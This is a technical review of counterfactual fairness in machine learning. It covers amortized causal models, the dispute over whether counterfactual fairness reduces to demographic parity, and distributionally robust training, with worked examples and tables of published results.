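With 1,000 records, CAFE's average predictions had an error of 0.094, compared with 0.142 and 0.235 for two methods that learn a distribution over graphs. CAFE is also fast because it does the heavy computation once, during training, an approach known as amortized inference. On a data set with 53 variables it took 0.12 seconds, while one of the other two methods took more than 13 hours.

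For fairness, reporting the whole distribution is more honest than reporting one number. But CAFE takes no background knowledge as input. If T were sex at birth, only the orderings with T first would make sense, and the effect of T would certainly be −1. CAFE would still assign a 50% probability to T having no effect.

Han and colleagues' tests, none of which concerned fairness, also show that the network's accuracy depends heavily on its training distribution. They retrained the same network only on causal models in which T directly affects Y and nothing else, then tested it on data in which Y causes T. Changing T should not change Y in such data, but the network's error rose from 0.00 to 1.20. Some departures from the assumptions did less harm. In a simulated factory with 104 unobserved variables, CAFE correctly predicted whether a part would have passed inspection in at least 98% of cases.

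*Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Stumpf and Quinzan, 2026) presents the other model, the Counterfactual Graph Neural Process, which trains on pairs of a case and its true counterfactual. When the pairs came from the same causal model as the test, its squared error was 1.6 to 7 times lower than that of competitors that had both the true graph and the same pairs.

One of these tests used a simulated loan data set in which gender affects education, income and loan size. The table gives the model's squared error with different inputs.

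| Inputs besides the person's own record | Squared error (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|
| None | 174 |
| True graph | 6.9 |
| 100 other records | 6.6 |
| 100 other records and true graph | 5.4 |

The 100 records were about as useful as the graph, and having both was only slightly better. This is the most direct evidence that data can replace a graph, but the method is hard to apply because the training pairs can come only from a simulator, and whoever writes it must specify both the arrows and the equations.

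Stumpf and Quinzan also trained the model on random causal models and applied it to the loan data without pairs from that data set. It still did better than competitors that used graphs learned from data. The model did less well on larger graphs. A version trained on ten variables and tested on up to 30 beat the strongest competitor in 10 of 35 comparisons, while versions trained at each size did so in 25.

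The model did worst on chest X-rays when one attribute, such as the patient's sex, was missing from training. The results look more like copying than the near-random guessing the researchers describe. When the model was asked for an image of the same patient with the other sex, a classifier assigned the output to that sex in at most about 4% of cases. This error is particularly dangerous in a fairness audit, because if the counterfactual patient is nearly identical to the real one, almost any diagnostic model will treat the two alike and pass the audit.

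### When the data change

None of these papers measured whether FairPFN, CAFE or the Counterfactual Graph Neural Process keeps fairness gaps small under distribution shift. The closest evidence concerns TabPFN, which also trains on artificial causal models but has no fairness objective.

Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, simulated selection bias by removing 70% of one subgroup from the training data. For the Adult dataset, the subgroup was women with long working hours, who they imagined would be less willing to report their income. They compared the results with those from an unbiased sample, also of 500 records. The gaps below are averages over race and sex.

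| Model | Parity gap, unbiased | Parity gap, biased | Equalized odds gap, unbiased | Equalized odds gap, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random forest | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Small neural network | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

TabPFN's gaps widened about as much as the other models' did, and the random forest had smaller gaps at the same accuracy. On the law school data, selection bias narrowed TabPFN's gaps. Training on causal models therefore did not consistently protect against wider gaps.

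Liu and colleagues also added a feature that predicted the outcome during training but predicted the opposite in the test. TabPFN still did well on a data set of heart patients, with 87% accuracy against 49% for logistic regression. On the law school data, its accuracy fell to 21%, while the random forest's was 56%.

Changes in group sizes can also cause problems. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports simulations in which two majority groups made up 90% of the training data, but all four groups were equally common in the test data. TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across groups and was about 31% in the worst one. The version tested predicts by a weighted vote of the labelled records. Records from a case's own group received 97% of the weight for a typical majority case, but only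 23% for a typical minority case.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that the predictive performance of every tabular foundation model it tested fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under distribution shifts in three real data sets. It did not measure fairness.

FairPFN has a further weakness under shift because it bases its correction on the records it is given. Suppose locals earn 0.2 more than immigrants because of their nationality in the country that supplied the records, but only 0.1 more in the country where a bank uses the model. A correction based on the old records would take off 0.2 and leave locals 0.1 too low. The residual method of Kusner and colleagues would make the same mistake even with a correct graph, because the size of the effect changes but the arrows don't. Labelled records from the new country would solve the problem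 for both methods. The residual method would need a new regression, while FairPFN would only need the new records as input.

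## The claim that counterfactual fairness is demographic parity

The methods for partial graphs and the pre-trained models both aim at counterfactual fairness with less causal knowledge. If counterfactual fairness were the same thing as a group statistic, anyone with predictions and group labels could enforce and check it without a causal graph. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue for this equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. Some later work takes their result as settled, including *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025).

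The claim is surprising because demographic parity is such a weak constraint. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a university could satisfy demographic parity even if the only women it admitted had faced few barriers.

### Two short proofs

Rosenblatt and Witter start by assuming that latent variables, such as a student's unmeasured knowledge, are independent of the sensitive attribute A. They point out that structural causal models have no arrows into their noise terms, and they know of no fairness model with arrows into A. They also argue on moral grounds that latent variables are supposed to capture what is within a person's control, which should not depend on race or sex.

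Under this assumption, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. For people in group a with features x, it requires the same probability of a prediction y under their actual attribute as under another value a′. Averaging both probabilities over the features of everyone in group a gives

P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a)

Once we fix the attribute at a′, the prediction depends only on latent variables, which have the same distribution in both groups. The right-hand side therefore equals P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a′). So groups a and a′ receive the prediction y at the same rate, which is demographic parity. Fawkes and colleagues proved the same result independently a few months earlier.

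For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter prove that any predictor with demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial modification. They define each person's latent variable, u, as the old predictor's prediction for that person. Demographic parity makes u independent of A, as the assumption requires. The new predictor outputs u, so everyone gets the same prediction as before. Changing A does not change a latent variable, so it does not change the prediction either.

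### Rescaling against causal models

If the equivalence holds, simple ways of equalizing groups should do as well as causal algorithms. Rosenblatt and Witter tested two of them on the law school data, both starting from the predictions of an ordinary linear model. The z-score rule measures how many standard deviations a student's prediction is from their group's average, then places it the same number of standard deviations above or below the average for all students. The percentile rule gives a student at the 70th percentile of their group the prediction at the 70th percentile of the whole population.

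The groups were the four combinations of two races and two sexes. The last column gives the p-value of a test for differences between the groups' predictions. A tiny value means demographic parity fails.

| Method | Test RMSE | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.881 | below 10⁻¹⁷⁸ |
| All except race and sex | 0.933 | below 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| Latent knowledge | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Residuals | 0.908 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
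| z-score rule | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Percentile rule | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the two rules outperform all three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness, and report that loan data and an artificial health data set confirm their findings. The table supports a narrower conclusion. The residual method was more accurate than either rule, though it failed the parity test. The model without race and sex stands in for the method that uses only non-descendants of A, which has no inputs left on these data, and is not itself an algorithm for counterfactual fairness. The two rules had about 2% less error than the one remaining causal method, which passed the parity test.

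The residual method assumes that its two residuals are independent of race and sex, but they also differed between groups. Race and sex therefore do more than shift everyone's scores by a fixed amount, and the method's equations are wrong for these data. A parity test can thus show that a causal model is wrong, although passing the test does not prove the model right.

The two rules also preserve the linear model's ranking of people within each group. The causal methods considerably reordered a sample of 40 Black men, and Rosenblatt and Witter think a stable order makes an algorithm more trustworthy. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) replies that methods using different information will naturally rank people differently when grades are so hard to predict. Silva found that the linear model's ranking agreed poorly with students' true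 first-year grades, so there is little reason to preserve it.

### Two worlds with the same data

Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, accepts the first theorem for the simplest causal models but rejects the converse. Silva objects that labeling a number a latent variable, as in the proof of the converse, does not give it the causal properties of one.

A small example shows the difference. Let A and U be independent fair coins. In the "copy" world, the feature X always equals U. In the "flip" world, X equals U when A = 0 and 1 − U when A = 1.

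| A | U | X in the copy world | X in the flip world | X in the flip world after changing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both worlds, each combination of A and X makes up a quarter of the data. The worlds would also look the same in an experiment that assigned A at random. If the prediction is X, half of each group receives a 1, so demographic parity holds in both worlds. But changing A changes everyone's prediction in the flip world and nobody's in the copy world.

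Under the proof of the converse, X would count as a latent variable. This is correct in the copy world, but in the flip world X is an effect of A that happens to be statistically independent of it. A fair predictor in the flip world would reverse X for everyone with A = 1, which recovers U. This predictor also satisfies demographic parity in the copy world, but there it would be unfair to everyone. Someone with only the data therefore has two predictors that satisfy demographic parity, X itself and the reversed version, and each is counterfactually fair in only one of the worlds.

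Rosenblatt and Witter partly anticipate this, writing that in their setting they "can build a causal model of our choice". Read this way, the converse is true but weak. For any predictor with demographic parity, some causal model fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually fair. But an applicant wants to know what would have happened under the process that actually produced the data, and nobody can choose that process. Álvarez (2026) notes in *Implementing Causal Perception* that two people with different causal models can disagree about whether the same criterion holds.

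A defender of the equivalence could dismiss the flip world as a freak, because A affects X in ways that cancel out exactly. Silva's own example needs no such coincidence in nature. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve in each group, with different averages and spreads, and that a predictor applies the z-score rule. Let ρ be the correlation between the score a person would have in group 0 and the score the same person would have in group 1. For someone in group 0 who is 2 standard deviations above average, the z-score as a member of group 1 would have

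mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ²

If ρ = 1, the person would be exactly 2 standard deviations above the other group's mean, and the z-score rule is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, the person would on average be 1 standard deviation above that mean, give or take 0.87. Nobody ever observes the same person in both groups, so we can't estimate ρ from data. The rule produces demographic parity whatever ρ is, because the designer built it to cancel the differences between the groups.

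The z-score rule thus depends on the causal assumption that people would keep their relative position if they changed groups. In Silva's summary, demographic parity yields counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions.

### Exceptions to the first theorem

Counterfactual fairness doesn't always imply demographic parity, either. It allows a predictor to use causes of A, such as a mother's race, and such a predictor can easily violate parity. Path-specific versions that allow some effects of A, as many people would in the Berkeley admissions case, don't imply parity either.

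Selection is a more common problem. Suppose that talent is equally common among people with and without a disability. People without a disability apply to law school if they are in the top half for talent, but people with one apply only if they are in the top tenth. A predictor that uses talent alone is counterfactually fair, because disability does not affect talent. But applicants with a disability receive higher predictions on average, so demographic parity fails. A causal model fitted only to applicants, with the usual assumption of independent noise, would remove that difference. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that in many applications such models give demographic parity "with no extra causal interpretation".

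Silva answers that counterfactual fairness can still reward such applicants. Suppose two applicants have the same test score, only one has the disability, and the disability never raises a score. The applicant with the disability would have scored at least as well without it, and the other would have scored no better with it. A predictor that gives positive weight to both of a person's possible scores therefore rates the applicant with the disability at least as highly. This is right for applicants with equal scores, but it does not correct a model that gets the group averages wrong.

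Fawkes and colleagues use the Adult data to show that selection can make counterfactuals wrong. Women in the population were about 0.48 times as likely as men to be in the data. If the standard assumptions held, any woman in the data would have been about 2.1 times as likely to be included had she been a man. But Adult includes everyone in the census sample who meets fixed conditions, such as working more than zero hours. A woman who met them had an inclusion probability of 1, so her probability as a man would have been about 2.1, which is impossible. Therefore, if sex is as good as random in the whole population, no causal model with independent noise and no arrows into sex can give correct counterfactuals for Adult.

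### Parity among people of equal ability

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different group statistic. It assumes a latent ability V that is independent of the sensitive attribute and can be calculated from a person's features and group. A student's counterfactual self has the same ability but a new draw of luck, such as whether a noisy neighbour disturbs their homework. The paper proves that this version of counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same V.

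Overall parity is weaker, as their artificial data show. In those data, higher ability raises the feature X in one group and lowers it in the other, much as in the flip world. Enforcing overall parity left 25% of the original model's counterfactual unfairness. Their own method, which enforces parity at each level of ability, left almost none, but it had about 18% more error than the overall method.

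On the law school data, they estimated ability once with a causal model like that of Kusner and colleagues and once with a neural network called a variational autoencoder. The table gives each result as a multiple of the unconstrained model's result.

| Source of V | Parity enforced | RMSE | Counterfactual unfairness | Overall parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Overall | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
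| Causal model | At each level of V | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder | Overall | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder | At each level of V | 1.002 | 0.200 | 0.769 |

With the causal model, overall parity removed 91% of the counterfactual unfairness, so the two criteria nearly coincided. With the autoencoder, overall parity made counterfactual unfairness almost 17 times as large, though the starting value may have been small. The last row suggests that the autoencoder's V was not independent of race, because if it had been, equal predictions at each level of V would also have closed the overall gap. Whether parity is a good substitute for counterfactual fairness therefore depends on what counts as ability, which is a causal judgement.

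### Three sources of bias

Anthis and Veitch take a middle position. They show that counterfactual fairness can be equivalent to a group statistic, but that the right statistic depends on how bias entered the data.

Their main condition is that the association between A and the outcome is "purely spurious". Write X⊥ for the part of a person's features that A does not affect. The condition is

Y is independent of X, given X⊥ and A

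Anthis and Veitch assume that, among people with the same A, only the part of the features that A does not affect carries information about the outcome. Berkeley admissions violate this assumption, because sex affects the choice of department and department affects admission. Anthis and Veitch also assume that A shares no causes with the other variables and that no causal effects cancel exactly.

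A counterfactually fair predictor uses only X⊥. The group statistic it satisfies depends on how X⊥, A and Y are connected in the data:

| Source of bias | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police record crimes by one race more often, but race does not affect who commits them | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | The data cover only people who had lab tests, which sick people and wealthy people have more often | Equalized odds |
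| Selection on predictors | A bank has data only on its customers, and both financial records and A affect who becomes one | Calibration |

With measurement error, A distorts the recorded outcome but has no connection to X⊥, so predictions have the same distribution in both groups. With selection on the label, X⊥ and A become associated in the data only through the outcome, so the association disappears among people with the same outcome, which gives equalized odds. With selection on predictors, A and the outcome are associated only through X⊥, so people with the same X⊥ have the same outcome rate in both groups.

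In a hypothetical population of 1,000 wealthy and 1,000 poor people, 200 people in each group are sick. A blood marker, which wealth does not affect, is positive for 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The hospital has tested all the wealthy people and all the sick poor people, but only 200 of the 800 healthy poor people. In its data, the marker is positive for 24% of the wealthy and 45% of the poor. A model that predicts disease from the marker is counterfactually fair and satisfies equalized odds, but it violates demographic parity by 21 points. Someone who believed that counterfactual fairness is generally equivalent to demographic parity would change the model to remove this gap, even though the model was already fair.

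Two of the links in the table need qualification. Calibration follows if the prediction is a probability, but not always if it is a yes or no. Suppose a bank approves applicants with a 60% or a 90% chance of repaying. If most approved applicants in one group have a 90% chance and most in the other have a 60% chance, the groups' repayment rates will differ, even though the bank treats applicants with the same chance of repaying the same way.

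Anthis and Veitch suggest enforcing counterfactual fairness with existing tools for group fairness, which raises a second difficulty. A model trained for demographic parity may reach it by combining features so that A's effects cancel across the group, as the z-score rule does, but their theorem assumes that no such cancellation occurs. The right statistic is therefore safer for rejecting a model than for certifying one trained to satisfy it.

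### Accuracy in an unbiased population

Fairness usually appears to reduce accuracy because researchers measure accuracy on biased data. In the hospital's data, 20% of the wealthy and 50% of the poor are sick, so a model that also uses wealth would do better. In the whole population, wealth does not help predict the disease, and the same model would do worse.

Anthis and Veitch turn this into a theorem. The counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest error on the biased data also has the lowest error of all predictors, fair or unfair, in a population without the selection. This holds if the bias comes from selection on predictors, or if it comes from selection on the label and the outcome is equally common in the data and the population. The hospital does not meet the second condition, because 29% of the people in its data are sick, compared with 20% of the population. A model trained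 there would overestimate everyone's risk. The theorem does not cover measurement error, where the labels are wrong.

They tested this on Adult with an invented sensitive attribute. Half the people received A = 1, and the researchers changed the recorded race of 80% of those people to "Other", so that A affected one feature. They then added each kind of bias in turn. Their fair predictor averages an ordinary model's predictions for both values of A:

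P(A = 1) × f(X, 1) + P(A = 0) × f(X, 0)

The table gives accuracy on the unbiased data.

| Bias in training data | With A | Without A | Averaged predictor | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 80.31% | 81.14% | 82.04% | 86.74% |
| Selection on the label | 85.66% | 86.52% | 86.63% | 86.55% |
| Selection on predictors | 87.00% | 86.98% | 86.99% | 86.80% |

In each case, the gap in the matching group statistic was at most 0.004, while the other gaps ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. The accuracy results are less striking, since most of the gain under selection on the label came from leaving out A, and the choice of model made no difference under selection on predictors. The experiment checks the mathematics rather than the real disparities in Adult, because the researchers created both the attribute and the biases. Sex, for example, probably affects income through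 working hours, in which case the association is not purely spurious.

That also matters for the averaged predictor, because it switches A and leaves the other features unchanged. For Bob, it would switch his nationality but keep his income at 0.9. *CAFP* (2026) studies the same kind of averaging and guarantees exact demographic parity only if A is independent of the features and the groups are the same size.

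### Choosing the statistic

Using Anthis and Veitch's result requires much less than a full causal graph. One has to know that A does not affect the outcome, and whether the bias arose in recording outcomes, in selection by outcome or in selection by features, but not how the features affect one another.

The data alone cannot supply this knowledge. The hospital's table would look the same if it had tested everyone and poverty caused the disease. The model would still satisfy equalized odds but would no longer be counterfactually fair, because wealth would affect the marker through the disease.

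Several biases can also occur together. If police bias distorts arrest records and those records also determine who is in the data, none of the three statistics is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. Such combinations are probably common, because many standard data sets have both unreliable outcomes and missing people.

### Are causally fair decisions worse for everyone?

So far the dispute has been about whether a group statistic can deliver counterfactual fairness. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, question whether decision-makers should want it. They imagine a college that sees only applicants' races and test scores and can admit a fixed share of them. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation and scores. Each stakeholder values admitting an applicant at

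P(graduates if admitted) + λ if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group

where λ is zero or more and differs between stakeholders. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if some other affordable policy is better by every stakeholder's measure. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this is true of counterfactually fair policies, and of several other causal kinds, for almost every distribution of applicants.

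In their example, counterfactual fairness even requires the college to hold a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance of admission. The applicants with the highest chance, p, might have had any test score if they had been of the other race. Counterfactual fairness requires their average chance over those scores to be p too. No chance exceeds p, so everyone of the other race must have a chance of exactly p. The remaining applicants would also have had a chance of p if they had been of that race, so their actual chance must be p.

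Admitting students by lottery can leave the college with fewer graduates and less diversity than selecting them by score. Suppose the college can admit 300 of 1,000 applicants. High scorers have an 80% chance of graduating and low scorers 40%. There are 400 high scorers among 800 majority applicants and 80 among 200 minority applicants. A lottery would admit about 60 minority students and produce about 178 graduates. Admitting all 80 high-scoring minority applicants and 220 high-scoring majority applicants would produce 240 graduates.

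The lottery result has exceptions. If race shifts every applicant's score by the same amount, the college can set a separate threshold for each race and remain counterfactually fair. The residual method makes this assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect real effects to vary more from person to person. They also note that if the college recorded applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, a fair policy could select people by age but still not by test score.

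Silva's note contains a reply to this paper, though it does not name it. Counterfactual fairness limits the information that goes into a prediction, and a college can then weigh predictions against other goals, such as diversity. Silva writes that anyone who expects the criterion alone to give good allocations has "seriously misunderstood it". Separating prediction from decision in this way is reasonable, but if the final decisions are not counterfactually fair, applicants have no assurance that their race made no difference to whether they got in.

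Silva also objects to treating people's present odds as fixed. A business owner who faces local prejudice may really be more likely to default on a loan, but governments or charities could share that risk so that the bank doesn't have to refuse the loan. Nilforoshan and colleagues' measure takes the existing chances of graduating as given. It also leaves out stakeholders who care about equal treatment for its own sake, so "every stakeholder" covers only those who judge a policy by graduates and diversity.

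Anthis and Veitch's accuracy theorem doesn't refute the objection, because it assumes that A does not affect the outcome and that the data only make it appear to. In the college example, however, unequal schooling does lower some students' chances of graduating.

The objection does not favour group statistics either, because Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, which involves no counterfactuals. They suggest choosing policies by their expected consequences instead. This does not require knowing what would have happened if an applicant's race had been different, but it does require estimating whether each applicant would graduate if admitted. That is still a causal question, because a college cannot observe how the applicants it rejected would have done there.

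## Distributionally robust training, which uses no graph

Most of the methods described so far remove an effect of the sensitive attribute, or close a gap between groups, in the data at hand. A hospital or bank that uses the model elsewhere has no assurance about the gaps there. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) addresses this problem by minimizing the model's worst-case loss over a chosen set of populations. Choosing the set doesn't require a causal graph, but it requires a judgement about what could change.

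### From the average to the worst case

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the training data, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on each case. DRO replaces this average with a maximum over a set 𝒬 of distributions:

minimize over θ the maximum over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(θ; X, Y)]

Here E_Q is the average over a population with distribution Q. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ERM.

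𝒬 is often a ball, which contains every distribution within a fixed distance of the training data. The distance can be a divergence, which compares how likely each kind of record is under the two distributions. Such a ball contains reweighted versions of the training data but no new kinds of record. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far records have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If 10% of people earn 0.2 more than before and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

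Group DRO uses a different set, which contains all mixtures of predefined groups:

Q = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_G P_G

P_g is the distribution of records within group g, and the weights q are shares that add to 1. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The worst mixture therefore consists entirely of the group with the largest loss, and group DRO minimizes that loss.

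Suppose that 90% of a clinic's patients belong to group A and 10% to group B, and that a model has a loss of 0.1 on A and 0.5 on B. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. At a clinic where the groups are equally large, its average loss is 0.30. A second model has a loss of 0.25 on both groups, so its average loss is 0.25 whatever the mix of patients. ERM selects the first model and group DRO selects the second. The first model has the lower average loss until group B exceeds 37.5% of patients, and the second model's loss on group A is 2.5 times the first model's.

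### The group DRO algorithm

Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues applied DRO to fairness in 2018, using a divergence ball and no group labels. They were concerned about services that work badly for a minority, whose members then leave and become rarer in the data. A large enough ball contains the distribution of every group above a chosen size, so the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. But the ball also contains any other equally large collection of hard cases, including people whose records are wrong.

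Shiori Sagawa and colleagues developed group DRO for neural networks in work published in 2020, with group labels in the training data. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, build on an algorithm of this kind:

1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the training data.
2. Calculate the model's average loss L_g in each group.
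3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

With η = 1, the clinic's smaller group starts with a weight of 0.1. After one round its weight is 0.1e^0.5 / (0.9e^0.1 + 0.1e^0.5), or about 0.14. If the losses stayed the same, it would have more than half the weight after six rounds. In practice the model changes too, and it improves most on the groups with the most weight.

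A large neural network can fit every training record perfectly. It then has no loss in any group, so the algorithm has nothing to rebalance, even if the network does badly on new members of one group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stressed regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

### What the guarantee covers

Group DRO's guarantee assumes that each group has the same distribution in the new setting as in the training data. Suppose the smaller group's loss of 0.25 is an average of 0.2 for city patients, who make up 90% of the group, and 0.7 for rural patients. At a clinic where half the group is rural, the group's loss is 0.45. No mixture of the original groups matches this population, so the guarantee does not apply.

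In causal graph terms, group DRO assumes that the environment affects only the proportion of people in each group. This is the narrow kind of demographic shift, which changes neither the demographic parity gap nor the equalized odds gap of any model. Protecting against this shift therefore protects only against a higher overall loss. Any improvement in the gaps has to come from the extra weight given to the worst-off group during training.

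Equal losses do not guarantee small gaps either. A lender could misjudge 25% of applicants in each of two groups, but wrongly reject people in one group and wrongly approve them in the other. Defining the groups by both sensitive attribute and outcome avoids this. If a model predicts who has a high income, for example, its accuracy among high earners of one race is the true-positive rate for that race, and its accuracy among low earners of that race is 1 minus the false-positive rate. If every group's accuracy is at least 90%, neither rate can differ by more than 10 points between races.

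A ball covers changes within groups, but it may cover far too much. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, calculate how large a ball must be to contain a given change in the mix. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities. For the clinic's change from 10% to 50%, the divergence is

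0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51

If the first model's losses are read as error rates, it is wrong for 14% of the original patients and 30% of those at the second clinic. A ball with radius 0.51 also contains a population in which the model is wrong for 57% of patients, because the reweighting can put extra weight on exactly the cases the model gets wrong. Training against that population prepares for a shift that is much worse than the one of interest and will probably never happen.

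### Adult with shifted education levels

Konti and colleagues tested ERM, a Wasserstein form of plain DRO, group DRO and their own method on the Adult census data. Their method places a Wasserstein ball around each group's distribution and then takes the worst mixture. They divided 47,621 people into six groups by race (White, Black or other) and income (above or below $50,000). White people with low incomes made up 64% of the data, and Black people with high incomes about 1%. The training data contained equal numbers of people at each education level, but the test data kept the natural proportions. All figures in the table are averages over ten runs.

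| Method | Average accuracy of the six groups | Worst group's accuracy | Difference between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Plain DRO | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Group DRO | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Group DRO with balls | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

Plain DRO did no better than ERM because its ball of distributions is centered on the pooled data, in which the largest groups dominate. Knowing the groups helped much more than protecting against shifts in general.

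It is less clear that Group DRO improved fairness. ERM's accuracy was almost 1 for its best group but only 0.55 on average, which suggests that it labelled nearly everyone as low-income. That label is right for three of the groups and wrong for the other three. A model that does this for every race has a small equalized odds gap, like the model that gives everyone the same prediction. Most of ERM's difference of 0.92 was therefore probably between high and low earners, not between races. Group DRO made the model far more useful for high earners, but these figures do not show whether it brought the races closer together.

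ERM was also a weak baseline. Its group accuracies imply an overall accuracy only slightly above the 76% achieved by labelling everyone as low-income, and other researchers' ordinary models do considerably better on Adult. Konti and colleagues list only 200 training steps, so longer training might have helped. Lowering the threshold for predicting a high income might have achieved much of group DRO's gain, but the experiment did not test this.

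A second experiment varied the share of highly educated people in the test population from 10% to 90%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was now only about 0.40 to 0.45, compared with 0.60 to 0.63 for the version with balls. Such a gap is expected when education levels change within the groups, but group DRO did about equally badly at every mix, including the even one, so distance from the training data cannot be the whole explanation.

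### Fairness gaps in new places

A more direct test of fairness is to train a model in some places and measure its gaps in another. In *FEED*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this with four data sets. One covers police stops in New York in 2011, where the task is to predict whether a person suspected of having a weapon had one. They trained on four of the city's five boroughs, tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each borough. The sensitive attribute was whether the person was Black.

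They compared ERM and group DRO with invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method for finding features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training domain. The table also covers two sets of photographs, FairFace and YFCC. The FairFace task was to tell whether a person was at least 50 years old. The sensitive attribute was gender, and each of seven racial groups served in turn as the new domain. The YFCC task was to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones, and the domains were periods of time. The sensitive attribute was whether the photograph came from North America, so the equalized odds gaps for YFCC are weak evidence of how people are treated. The equalized odds gap is the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

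| Data set | Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police stops | ERM | 62.0% | 0.077 | 0.066 |
| | Group DRO | 62.3% | 0.087 | 0.076 |
| | IRM | 59.5% | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| FairFace | ERM | 90.4% | 0.059 | 0.074 |
| | Group DRO | 90.1% | 0.052 | 0.065 |
| | IRM | 79.0% | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| YFCC | ERM | 87.9% | 0.077 | 0.011 |
| | Group DRO | 80.6% | 0.078 | 0.013 |
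| | IRM | 68.0% | 0.050 | 0.015 |

Group DRO did not reliably narrow the gaps. On the police data, both of its gaps were wider than ERM's in all five boroughs, though some differences were tiny. On FairFace, its gaps were slightly narrower. IRM roughly halved the gaps on the police data but lost 2.5 points of accuracy. Its narrower parity gaps on FairFace are less impressive. A model that is often wrong can have a small gap simply because its predictions carry little information, and IRM's accuracy was only 59% on Indian faces and 61% on Middle Eastern ones, compared with 87% and 92% for ERM.

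The fourth data set consists of handwritten digits on black or white backgrounds, with the background as the sensitive attribute. Among the red digits, the background has a 0.9 correlation with the correct answer. All three methods had an accuracy of at least 97% on those digits and a parity gap of about 0.8. Any model that predicts such data correctly will have a large parity gap, however it was trained.

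The comparison is not entirely fair to group DRO. Jiang and colleagues do not specify which groups they gave it. If these were the training boroughs, group DRO minimized the loss in the worst borough, and its objective did not include the gap between races. To target that gap, a developer would have to define the groups by race and outcome.

Their own method, FEED, had a parity gap of 0.037 and an equalized odds gap of 0.031 on the police data, with an accuracy of 62.5%. It separates each record into "content", which determines the label, "style", which varies between domains, and a sensitive part. It then trains the model to give the same prediction when the style and the sensitive part change, and penalizes gaps between groups. FEED needs no graph for a particular data set, but the division into three parts is itself a causal assumption. If race affects a feature that FEED treats as content,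 the method will leave that effect in place.

The results for medicine are similarly modest. In 2022, Stephen Pfohl and colleagues used hospital records to compare DRO with variants of ordinary training at predicting deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. With few exceptions, no method did better for the patient groups they examined than ordinary training on all the data. Reweighting cannot add information that the records lack, and Pfohl and colleagues suggested that helping the worst-off groups might require collecting more data on them, or data with less noise.

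### Causal knowledge and the choice of set

The choice of 𝒬 therefore matters a lot. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, note that a ball describes a shift's size but not how it arises. A large ball may contain shifts the real process could never produce, and a small one may leave out shifts that matter. A causal model can narrow 𝒬 by specifying which mechanisms may change.

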